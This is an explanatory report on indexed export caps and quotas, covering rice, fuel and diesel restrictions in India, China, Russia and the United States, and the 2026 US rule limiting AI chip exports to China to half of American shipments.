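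Importing countries paid more for rice. In the Philippines, it cost 24 percent more in March 2024 than a year earlier. The government had capped rice prices for a month in 2023, and in 2024 it cut its rice tariff from 35 to 15 percent.

The ban helped Indian shoppers less than the government had hoped. In February 2024 the government reported that retail rice prices had risen 14.5 percent in a year despite the ban and a good harvest, and it began selling cheap rice under its own brand. World prices had risen about twice as fast, so the ban probably held the Indian price down. But the government had also pushed the price up when it raised the minimum it paid farmers for rice by 7 percent.

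India's 2023/24 rice harvest was a record, despite fears of crop failure, and by September 2024 state warehouses held about 32 million tonnes, more than twice the official reserve requirement. The government removed most of the limits within a few weeks and later sold surplus rice to ethanol distilleries. Exports recovered to more than 21 million tonnes in 2025, and Thai rice fell below $400 a tonne. India quickly won back its customers, much as Indonesia had with palm oil.

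### China's fuel quotas and the stock floor

The fuel shortage of 2026 had two causes besides export limits. The war on Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to much of the Persian Gulf's oil and refined fuel, and Ukrainian drones damaged Russian refineries. At least 10 percent of the world's refining capacity was offline by September, according to *Why Trump banning diesel exports would upset the U.S. oil sector* (Blum, 2026).

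For years, China has allowed fuel exports only under quotas, which it issues in periodic batches to mostly state-owned refiners. It tightened the system in March 2026 without announcing it and loosened it in July. Ma (2026), in *As Iran war drags on, China keeps tight grip on fuel exports*, reports from unnamed sources that refiners could then export only within their quotas and only if they kept their stocks above the end-of-February level.

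The quota is fixed, but the stock floor ties exports to home supply. Up to its quota, a refiner can export whatever stock it started with above the floor, plus what it makes, minus what it sells at home. Suppose the floor is 8 units and the refiner starts with 10, makes 100 and sells 80 at home. It can export up to 22. If it sells 90 at home, it can export only 12. Each extra unit sold at home lowers the limit by one unit, much as extra home needs did under the American soybean licences of 1973. Under the Chinese rule, a refiner can therefore raise this limit by making more fuel, but not by selling more at home.

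### Russia's diesel ban

Russia, the second-largest diesel exporter after the United States, briefly tied diesel exports to domestic sales by a fixed ratio in 2023. The government banned most diesel exports on 21 September and two weeks later let producers export again by pipeline and port if they sold at least half their diesel in Russia. This domestic market obligation had a cap ratio of 1, meaning producers could export no more than they sold at home. Traders, who buy fuel in Russia to resell it, got no such permission and faced a heavy export duty. The state partly compensates refiners for selling at home below the export price, so a trader who exports that fuel gains the benefit of the subsidy.

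Russia's diesel export ban of 8 July 2026 also covered producers. The government first extended it to 31 October, citing harvest demand, according to Enerdata's *Russia extends diesel export ban for direct producers amid global supply concerns* (2026). It then extended the ban to 31 January 2027, when the separate ban on traders was already due to end, according to Xinhua's *Russia extends ban on diesel exports by producers till Jan. 31* (2026).

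In October the government exempted several refiners and gave them fixed quotas that totalled half a million tonnes. It planned about four times that amount for November.

Russia went further than in 2023 because its refineries were damaged. Its nominal diesel output is about 40 percent above home use, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Russia Extends Diesel Export Ban Until Year End* (2026). In a normal year it can therefore export about 0.4 tonnes for each tonne sold at home, so a cap ratio of 1, or even 0.5, would not bind. But Blum reports that drones had knocked out about 40 percent of refining capacity. On these figures, Russia could meet only about 84 percent of its diesel needs even if it exported nothing. Other estimates put normal output near twice home use, which would leave a small surplus after the damage.

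Smaller countries that depend on Russian fuel worried about their own supply. Kyrgyzstan, which buys nearly all its fuel from Russia, banned fuel exports until its market was "saturated", according to Zawya's *Kyrgyzstan bans fuel exports indefinitely amid Russian supply fears*. The end of the ban depends on domestic supply, but the volume of exports allowed does not, and officials decide when the market is saturated.

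### The American response to the Russian ban

Importers did not retaliate against Russia, and the United States made a concession under pressure from high prices before the November elections. On 9 October, after a call between Presidents Trump and Putin, the US Treasury licensed trade in Russian diesel until 7 April 2027, and Russia then partly lifted its ban. *Trump–Putin agreement on diesel supplies* (2026), from the Polish state research centre OSW, calls this the largest departure so far from American sanctions policy towards Russia.

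Trump said Russia would supply more than 300,000 tonnes immediately, 500,000 in November and a million soon after, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US eases Russian diesel sanctions after Trump-Putin deal*. Ukraine objected that the money would prolong the war. gCaptain's *Russia Extends Ban On Most Diesel Exports Through January* (2026) reported that Russia shipped about 510,000 tonnes in October and planned to ship 2.15 million in November, a daily rate roughly two thirds of its 2025 average. US Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded that one tanker bound for the United States turn back.

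Russia does not seem to have imposed the ban to win this concession, since it had a shortage at home. But once the ban was in place, a government facing angry drivers had a strong reason to want it partly lifted.

### The US debate over a diesel ban

The average US diesel price rose from $3.50 a gallon in January to a record $6.53 on 22 September (Geman 2026, *Diesel dips below $6 per gallon for the first time in months*). With farmers about to harvest, Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa asked why the president did not embargo diesel as presidents in the 1970s had embargoed farm products. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, called for a three-month halt to exports.

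President Trump backed a ban on diesel exports on 22 September. Walker (2026) reported in *Trump backs ban on diesel exports* that economists expected a ban to help Americans briefly and raise prices elsewhere. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had dismissed the idea a week earlier. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a ban would push up most fuel prices, but he was open to voluntary limits or some kind of cap.

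Nobody published terms for a cap on US diesel exports. The United States exports about 0.35 barrels of diesel for each barrel it uses, so a cap tied to domestic use would have reduced exports only if it set a lower ratio. With output fixed at 5 million barrels a day, a ratio of 0.25 would have cut exports from about 1.3 million barrels a day to 1 million, and domestic buyers would have had to buy 300,000 more barrels a day.

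The dispute ended in a deal with other importers. On 1 October, the US Treasury secretary pressed Europe to release more fuel from its reserves. The next day, the G7 countries agreed to release 100 million barrels of oil and fuel over four months, starting with diesel, and promised not to restrict energy exports to one another, according to The New Indian Express' *G7 agree to release '100 mn barrels' of diesel and crude* (2026).

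Trump said the same day that a ban "was never really on the table", CNA's *Trump rules out diesel export ban after European release* (2026) reported. The United States is not known to have limited diesel exports by early December. The threat may have led the Europeans to act sooner, much as Australia's unused power over gas exports led its gas companies to do in 2017.

The promise covers only trade within the group. In March, the G7 energy and finance ministers had asked all countries to avoid "unjustified" restrictions on oil and gas exports, and a June statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada asked them to avoid "arbitrary" ones. Russia and China kept their restrictions. A government that considers its own limit justified can agree to either wording.

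### Would a ban have cut the supply of petrol?

Refiners said a diesel ban would leave Americans short of other fuels. A refinery separates crude oil by boiling point, so each barrel yields petrol, jet fuel and diesel together. According to Blum, analysts expected unsold diesel to fill the storage tanks, so refineries would process less crude and make less petrol and jet fuel too. Patrick De Haan of the price-tracking firm GasBuddy thought petrol could approach record prices. Experts interviewed for *Trump’s proposed diesel exports ban could hurt Texas refineries* (Nogueras Ramos, 2026) also warned of fuel shortages.

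The size of the effect depends on how easily refineries can change their mix of products. Suppose American refineries turn 15 million barrels of crude a day into 7.5 million of petrol, 5 million of diesel and 2.5 million of other products, and domestic buyers use 3.7 million of the diesel. These rounded figures are close to the real ones. The table shows what happens once storage tanks are full and no diesel can leave the country.

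| How refiners and drivers adjust | Cut in crude processed | Fall in petrol output |
|---|---|---|
| Refiners only process less crude | 26% | 26% |
| Refiners also turn a tenth of their diesel into petrol | 18% | 12% |
| Home buyers also use 5 percent more diesel | 14% | 8% |

The United States exports some petrol that refiners could sell at home instead, so supply to drivers would fall by less than output. Refiners could also turn some of their diesel into jet fuel, which is chemically similar and could still be exported under a diesel ban. During the pandemic in 2020 they did the reverse, blending unwanted jet fuel into diesel.

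Profits would also have kept refineries running for a while. If crude costs $100 a barrel, about the price in September, and each barrel yields half a barrel of petrol at $140 a barrel, a third of diesel at $210 and a sixth of other products at $100, the refiner takes in about $157. With running costs of $10, the diesel price could fall by two thirds, to about $70, before the refiner lost money. Storage would also have helped refineries keep running. American stocks of diesel and similar fuels were 97.8 million barrels in early July, and tanks had held about 180 million in 2020. The difference is about two months of exports at 1.3 million barrels a day, though much of the space may have been far from the Gulf Coast refineries.

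The economist Philip Verleger (2026), in *The Diesel Problem*, called a ban a mistake that could set off a global recession and would almost certainly cost American firms their long-term export contracts, but he rejected the industry's prediction that refineries would cut back. He gave no calculation, and his warning relies on the exaggerated story that the soybean embargo created Brazil's soybean industry.

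Actual export bans are a poor test of whether refineries cut output in response. In 2023, Russian wholesale diesel prices fell by about a fifth in the two weeks before the government reopened exports, which shows that a ban can lower domestic prices quickly. But the ban ended too soon to show whether refineries would cut back, and the government restored full subsidies to refiners when exports reopened. In October 2026, Russian refineries raised their activity by 25 percent as exports resumed, but drone attacks had also subsided.

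The refiners were probably right that a ban would raise prices and wrong to present the increase as immediate. A short ban would have lowered diesel prices near the Gulf Coast refineries, and helped less in places where pipelines and ships could not carry the extra fuel. A ban of several months would have raised the price of petrol. The refiners were earning record margins on exports, which gave them a strong reason to leave out the initial fall in diesel prices.

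### How much was the war and how much the limits

Russia's ban raised prices even in countries that no longer bought Russian diesel. Europe does not import it, but Turkey and Latin American buyers do, and after July they competed with Europe for other supplies, according to Fortune's *After threatening to ban U.S. exports of diesel fuel, Trump admits* (2026). Diesel prices reached records in both Europe and the United States.

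The timing makes it hard to blame the export limits for most of the rise in diesel prices. American prices surged in March and April, when exports from the Persian Gulf were collapsing and months before Russia's ban. China's curbs also began in March, so their effect cannot be separated from that of the war. Prices jumped on the day Russia announced its ban, but the United States launched new attacks on Iran within hours, so the ban may not have caused the jump.

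Russia's diesel export ban removed at most roughly 400,000 barrels a day from export, based on shipping data. Russia loaded an average of 817,000 barrels of diesel and similar fuel a day in 2025 but only 400,000 in June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia’s diesel export ban deals new shock to strained energy market* (2026). About half its exports had therefore disappeared before the ban, mainly because of drone damage and the domestic shortages it caused. The ban's own effect was probably smaller than 400,000 barrels a day, since the attacks continued through the summer.

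The world uses about 28 million barrels of diesel and similar fuels a day, so 400,000 barrels is about 1.4 percent. If a 10 percent price rise reduces demand by 1 to 2 percent, losing that much supply would raise prices by 7 to 14 percent. The price of American diesel rose by 87 percent between January and September. The estimate leaves out panic buying, which made the 2008 rice crisis much worse, but it also leaves out the diesel that the ban kept in Russia, where buyers would otherwise have had to import some or go without.

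By 16 November the price had fallen to just under $6 a gallon, 8 percent below its peak. Michael Lynch of the Energy Policy Research Foundation had predicted that the European stock release would cut American prices by 25 to 50 cents within weeks, and they fell by 37 cents between 2 October and mid-November. The release added about 830,000 barrels a day of crude and fuel, assuming none of it had already been promised in March, which analysts could not determine. Russia exported about 120,000 barrels a day in October. By mid-November, the partial lifting of the ban had probably done little except persuade traders that more diesel was coming.

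## The American cap on AI chips for China: origins and terms

Since 15 January 2026, companies that want to sell certain AI chips to China have had to show that these exports will not exceed half of what American customers have received. The rule is an export authorisation that contains an indexed cap. It implements a sale that President Trump announced in December 2025. It draws on the ratios the Biden administration used to limit where AI chips could go, and on a failed bill in Congress that would have made chipmakers serve Americans first.

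The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had restricted AI chips for China since October 2022 and normally refused licences for the most powerful ones. It argued that China's military would use them for planning, weapons modelling and surveillance.

### The Diffusion Rule's ratios

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for 18 close allies and for small orders. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) argued that any export raises the risk of theft or diversion, but that American developers may need large clusters of chips abroad to serve foreign customers and keep their lead.

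Cloud companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. In return, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), they had to keep at least 75 percent of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States. The limits applied to the total processing performance (TPP) of all the advanced chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

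An American company with a million identical chips would have to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 outside the United States and its allies, with no more than 70,000 in any one of those countries, so it would need at least four such countries to use its full allowance. A company at the 7 percent limit in the United Arab Emirates would have to install about 13 chips elsewhere for each one it added there.

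These limits were indexed caps on where a company kept its computing power, regardless of who first bought the chips. Companies had to report their holdings every February and August, including chips they had lost, scrapped or resold. A company that retired old chips at home would therefore have been allowed less computing power abroad.

For buyers without this authorisation, BIS set fixed quotas by country. Each country outside the allied group could receive 790 million TPP, roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and could double that by signing an agreement with Washington, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a note by the American law firm Perkins Coie. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota and refuse them afterwards. A chip three times as powerful would have used up three times as much of the quota, whereas a cloud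 company's allowance grew with the company.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for China, and neither the ratios nor the quotas opened a route there. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS did not enforce the rule in the meantime and formally repealed it only in late 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). The ratios therefore provide no evidence of how cloud companies would have responded.

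### The GAIN AI Act

In September 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text, in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), claimed that American buyers were waiting many months for chips because production for China and similar countries was taking up factory capacity.

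The bill would have made sellers offer Americans the chips first. Before selling to China or another country under an American arms embargo, a company would have had to publish the price and quantity and give Americans at least 15 business days to buy any part of the order on the same terms. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one, that it did not expect the export to create a backlog or take production capacity from Americans, and that it gave foreign buyers no better prices or terms. BIS would have had to refuse any application without the certificate. The bill also included a non-binding recommendation that BIS refuse all licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a threshold less than a third of the H200's TPP.

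The GAIN AI Act set no ratio. It would have let exporters sell abroad whatever Americans did not want, much as American soybean exporters could in 1973. If a company made 100 chips and Americans ordered 80, it could export 20, and if they ordered 110, it could export none. An indexed cap of 0.5 would let it export 33 in both cases and leave some American orders unfilled. Unlike a binding cap, the bill would not have made chips cheaper for Americans. They would have had the right to match a Chinese buyer's price, but a seller could clear its backlog by raising its American prices until fewer customers ordered.

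The House passed its defence bill without the amendment in September 2025, and the Senate passed a version with it in October (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, then drafted a House bill.

The draft *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) defined a backlog more precisely. A customer needed a purchase order, a contract or a formal request that stated quantity, price and delivery date, and the seller had to look 12 months ahead for shortages. The draft would also have exempted "trusted" American companies from licences for chips that they owned and operated abroad, outside the countries of concern, as long as they did not place a majority of their total TPP outside the United States. The Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration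 had abandoned five months earlier, had the same 50 percent limit.

Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the GAIN AI Act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips in large numbers, so both companies' positions matched their commercial interests. *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that clean energy for data centres and attracting engineers would do more for the American lead than the act.

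The White House also opposed the act, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, and in early December lawmakers left it out of the final defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called the decision a major victory for Nvidia.

### The H200 announcement

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the revenue. Nvidia had begun shipping the H200 in 2024, and its largest American customers had since moved to the newer Blackwell chips. Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

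The announcement extended an August arrangement in which Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from weaker chips designed for China. The announcement set no limit on quantity. The cap appeared five weeks later, in the rule that put the announcement into effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presented the rule as a way to strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

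### Which chips and buyers qualify

The January 2026 rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read and write its working memory, which often limits how quickly it can run a large AI model.

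The limits are just high enough to admit AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's main Blackwell chip far exceeds both limits. Weaker chips that still need a licence, such as Nvidia's H100, also qualify.

The Bureau of Industry and Security adds in the rule's summary that a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. The binding clauses contain no such date, so a chip that went on sale in March 2026 would fail the summary's condition but might satisfy the regulation itself.

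BIS now reviews applications for qualifying chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The change applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse an application if the seller ships the same chip from a factory in Taiwan, or if a Chinese company wants it for a data centre in another country. Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia.

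BIS issued the rule without asking for public comment, which American export control law allows. It expected the rule to produce about 100 more licence applications a year.

### The nine certificates

An applicant must supply nine certificates, or promise to supply them before exporting. Without them BIS presumes denial.

| Clause | What the applicant must certify or supply |
|---|---|
| (i) | The number of chips shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and the chip's specifications |
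| (ii) | Exports will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity |
| (iii) | Exports to China and Macau will stay within 50 percent of American shipments |
| (iv) | No military, weapons or blacklisted users, including users who connect remotely |
| (v) | The buyer's procedures for screening its own customers |
| (vi) | A list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places |
| (vii) | Limits on what cloud providers and their customers do with AI models trained on the chips |
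| (viii) | A description of physical security at the buyer's site |
| (ix) | An independent American laboratory will test every shipment |

Clauses (iv) to (viii) concern who uses the chips in China. For example, unless BIS agrees, a Chinese cloud company may not give the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers the model learned in training) to anyone not named in the licence application.

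The laboratory checks that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. It must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and hold no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample it picks from each batch. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certificates but does not say how.

### The promise to serve Americans first

Clause (ii) is the part of the rule closest to the GAIN AI Act, and it contains two promises. The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal delivery times. This goes further than the Senate bill, which covered only the same chip or a comparable one. Under the BIS rule, an H200 sale to China that delayed a Blackwell order in Texas would break the promise.

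But the rule is weaker than the bill in other ways. Exporters do not have to announce a proposed sale, so American customers do not get a chance to buy the chips first. The rule also does not define a normal delivery time, so if customers usually wait nine months for a chip, a nine-month wait presumably does not count as a delay.

The exporter must also certify that making chips for China will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. Foundries make chips that other companies design, and Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, points out that the H200 uses the same manufacturing process and advanced packaging as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. TSMC's chief executive had said that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand.

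CNAS therefore doubts that any exporter could credibly make this promise. That seems right for newly made chips, as long as foundries have more orders than they can fill. Exporting H200s that Nvidia already had in stock would use no foundry capacity. Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, in their own factories, so an export that used up scarce memory might satisfy the foundry promise but break the promise about delays.

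If officials applied clause (ii) strictly, it could stop exports long before they reached 50 percent of American sales. If they instead accepted a company's assurances, the 50 percent cap would become the main limit on quantity.

### How the 50 percent cap works

Under clause (iii), the total TPP of a chip exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total TPP of the same chip shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count of American shipments runs from the date the chip first went to commercial customers in the United States until the date of the licence application.

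The rule's preamble, which explains the regulation but does not bind exporters, describes the cap as a comparison of product shipments, while the regulation itself compares computing power. The two versions produce the same limit unless BIS treats faster and slower versions of a chip as one product.

Nvidia sells a slower H200 for standard servers, with a TPP of about 13,400. If Americans had bought 100 of these and nothing else, a cap counted in units would allow 50 exports of the faster version, while one counted in TPP would allow only 42. The regulation identifies a chip by its TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed, memory capacity and peak power, so BIS could also treat the two versions as separate products with separate caps.

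The clause does not limit the count to the applicant's own sales. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro also sell H200s inside complete machines. If the cap covers all sellers together, which is the more natural reading, a small exporter could not know how much of the cap was left unless BIS or Nvidia told it.

American rules and bills have used several similar-looking percentages that measure different things. The table shows each as a cap ratio, the number of units allowed abroad for each unit in the base.

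| Limit | Units in the base | Cap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, at most 50 percent outside the United States | A company's chips in the United States | 1 |
| Diffusion Rule, at most 25 percent outside the United States and its allies | A company's chips in those countries | 0.33 |
| Diffusion Rule, at most 7 percent in any one other country | A company's chips everywhere else | 0.075 |
| House GAIN AI draft, no majority outside the United States | A company's chips in the United States | About 1 |
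| January 2026 rule, 50 percent of American shipments | All shipments of one chip model for American use | 0.5 |

The cap is also less rigid than an ordinary quota. An exporter that exceeds it returns to a presumption of denial, which officials can override. CNAS describes the rule as a statement of current policy, because the administration can change it or approve exports above the threshold at any time.

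### The 25 percent tariff

On 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of the H200 and the MI325X. The tariff is a way to charge for sales to China, since the American constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the BIS rule requires a laboratory to test them in the United States before they go to China. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) concludes that the tariff would presumably apply when they enter the country.

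The tariff exempts chips imported to support the American technology supply chain, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A chip bound for a data centre in Ohio is therefore exempt, while an identical chip bound for Shanghai is taxed at 25 percent. The tariff is charged on the value declared to customs, so the government collects a quarter of the revenue only if that value equals the price the Chinese buyer pays.

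The tariff takes part of the quota rent. Suppose Chinese buyers would pay $50,000 for a chip that sells for $30,000 in the United States. Without the tariff, a seller at its cap would gain about $13,300 from the right to export one more chip, which is the $20,000 price gap divided by 1.5. A tariff of $12,500 would reduce that gain to $5,000.

If the Chinese price were below $40,000, the seller would make more by selling the chip at home, and the cap would not limit exports. This assumes that Americans still want to buy the chip for $30,000. If an ageing chip has few American buyers left, even a heavily taxed sale to China may be the seller's best option.

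### How many chips the cap allows

BIS has not published the limit for any chip, and only the sellers know exactly how many they have shipped. The best-known estimate is from CNAS. It uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, which put Nvidia's sales of Hopper chips at 4.3 million by the end of 2025. CNAS assumed that 2 million of these were H200s because the H200 came out later than the H100.

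It then estimated that 85 percent of the H200s, or 1.7 million, had gone to American customers. Half of that number set the limit at 850,000. The AMD chips that Epoch AI counted added the computing power of another 97,000 H200s worldwide, which raised the limit to about 890,000.

| Chips counted | Sold worldwide | Used in the United States | Limit for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2 million | 1.7 million | 850,000 |
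| H200 and MI325X | 2.1 million | 1.8 million | 890,000 |
| Every chip the rule newly allows | 5.4 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 million |

All figures are in H200 equivalents, meaning the number of H200s with the same computing power. In the last row, CNAS published only the limit, and the other two figures follow from its 50 and 85 percent. CNAS considered 2.3 million unlikely because the tariff covers only the H200 and the MI325X, and it assumed that the administration would license only chips on which it could collect the 25 percent fee.

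The 85 percent that CNAS used is a proxy. Epoch AI had found that the United States held 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2025 and that other countries apart from China held 11.5 percent. The American share outside China was therefore nearly 87 percent, which CNAS rounded down to 85. Changing the proxy by five percentage points would move the H200 limit by only 50,000 chips.

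The guess about how many Hopper chips were H200s affects the estimated limit much more. If Nvidia sold 1.5 million H200s, the limit would be about 640,000, and if it sold 2.5 million, about 1.06 million. BIS can calculate the limit more accurately because each applicant must report its American shipments. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), BIS had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China by the end of May 2026, which is close to CNAS's estimate for the H200 and MI325X together.

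CNAS expected Chinese factories to make chips equivalent to about 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the cap would allow China to import more than twice its own output. To estimate that output, CNAS averaged two very different forecasts, from Bloomberg and the research firm SemiAnalysis. It warned that production could be much higher if China overcame its shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

### Old chips and chips made for China

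Because the count starts at a chip's launch, nearly all of the H200's allowance had already accumulated when the rule began to apply to it, much like the export rights that Indonesian palm oil companies had saved up.

According to CNAS, cumulative American purchases of the H200 had largely levelled off by early 2026. The cap on it therefore works almost like a fixed lifetime quota of 850,000 chips. If Nvidia sold 50,000 H200s to Americans in 2026 and exported the full 850,000, it would export 17 that year for each one sold at home. It would still be within the cap of one export for every two domestic sales, because the cap applies to cumulative sales. To export another 50,000, it would have to sell 100,000 more H200s to Americans, who mostly want newer chips.

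American demand for newer chips does not raise the H200 limit, because each model has its own base. But if BIS allowed exports of the newer chips, past American sales would immediately count toward their limits. Suppose Americans had bought 4 million units of a chip twice as powerful as the H200. Raising the performance limits to admit that chip would allow exports of 2 million, equal in computing power to 4 million H200s. That is nearly five times CNAS's estimate of the H200 allowance, with the ratio still at 50 percent. The choice of which chips qualify can therefore matter more than the ratio.

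The base also never shrinks. An H200 that an American company bought in 2024 and scrapped in 2026 still adds half a chip to the export cap, whereas the Diffusion Rule counted only chips a company still owned.

Nvidia responded to earlier controls by designing chips that fell just under the American limits, the A800 and H800 and later the H20, and selling them almost entirely to Chinese customers. Under the cap, a company that designed a new chip this way would first have to sell two in the United States for each one it exported to China. A version with less memory or a slower connection would probably count as a new product, so its exports would depend on its own American sales. The cap does not cover chips too weak to need a licence, so companies can still design those for China alone.

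## What happened under the chip cap in 2026

By the end of May 2026, American officials had approved nearly as many AI chips for China as the 50 percent cap seems to have allowed. Chinese companies received few of them, mainly because their own government restricted imports.

### Licences for about ten buyers

Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by January, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock, and CNAS put the limit under the cap at about 850,000.

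By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Each could buy up to 100,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which cites the Financial Times. In July the department also approved purchases of Nvidia or AMD chips by two other firms and a unit of the telecoms company ZTE.

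Most public information about how BIS handled the applications comes from critics and unnamed sources. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in December that the administration "did not carefully vet and reject" applications (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Kessler told the committee in July that his department had given Congress a confidential list of applications and their status, so some lawmakers can compare approvals with the cap, but the public cannot.

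BIS was also slow to blacklist Chinese companies. Meeks complained in July that it had added none since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that the department was holding off on blacklisting more than 100 companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

BIS had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for export by the end of May, although CNAS had doubted that any exporter could credibly promise to serve Americans first when selling newly made H200s. Nvidia's existing stock could have covered most of that number. The rest would have needed new production, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said in January that H200s were "flowing through the line". The approvals suggest that officials did not apply the promise very strictly, but none of this proves that BIS waived a condition of the January rule.

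### From a few chips to $2.4 billion

No chips had arrived when Reuters reported the approvals in May. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

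Nvidia's accounts support him. H200 shipments to customers based in China accounted for less than 1 percent of its data centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The company told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on the chip in the first half of its financial year.

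Larger deliveries began in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave that figure on 17 November and said Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

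Nvidia had several possible reasons. Beijing was letting in few chips, Huang had resigned on 12 November, and Congress was preparing hearings on smuggling. BIS had also filed a new rule on 16 November, the day before the announcement, but it mainly concerns data centres and shipments outside China.

Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November. Two days later AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reported no change in the halt, and on 28 November The Star's *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reported "no sign of easing". On 1 December Huang defended licensed sales before House lawmakers, arguing that without them Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would have a protected home market in which to grow. Nvidia is not known to have resumed shipments by early December.

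### Did the cap ever bind?

The table compares several chip counts with CNAS's estimate of the H200 limit, 850,000. The first row includes AMD chips, so it uses the combined limit of 890,000.

| Count | Chips | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by BIS by the end of May | 879,000 | 99% |
| Reported in Hong Kong in early November | 600,000 | 71% |
| Beijing's reported ceiling for the mainland | Under 200,000 | Under 24% |
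| Implied by Nvidia's reported revenue | Under about 126,000 | Under 15% |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August | 20,000 | 2% |

Exports stayed below the limit on all of these counts, unless CNAS's estimate was much too high. If Nvidia had sold 1.5 million H200s worldwide, not the 2 million CNAS assumed, the limit would be about 640,000, and the chips in Hong Kong plus those already on the mainland would nearly have reached it.

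The cap may have limited licences instead. The ten approved buyers could get up to 100,000 chips each, or a million at most, just under CNAS's estimate of the limit. BIS and Nvidia may have divided the allowance among them. But BIS approved three more firms in July, so either there was still room under the cap or the match with CNAS's estimate was a coincidence.

Beijing restricted imports, so the American cap had little or no effect on how many chips Chinese companies could use. Without those restrictions, the cap would almost certainly have limited imports, because the orders reported in January were more than twice what it allowed.

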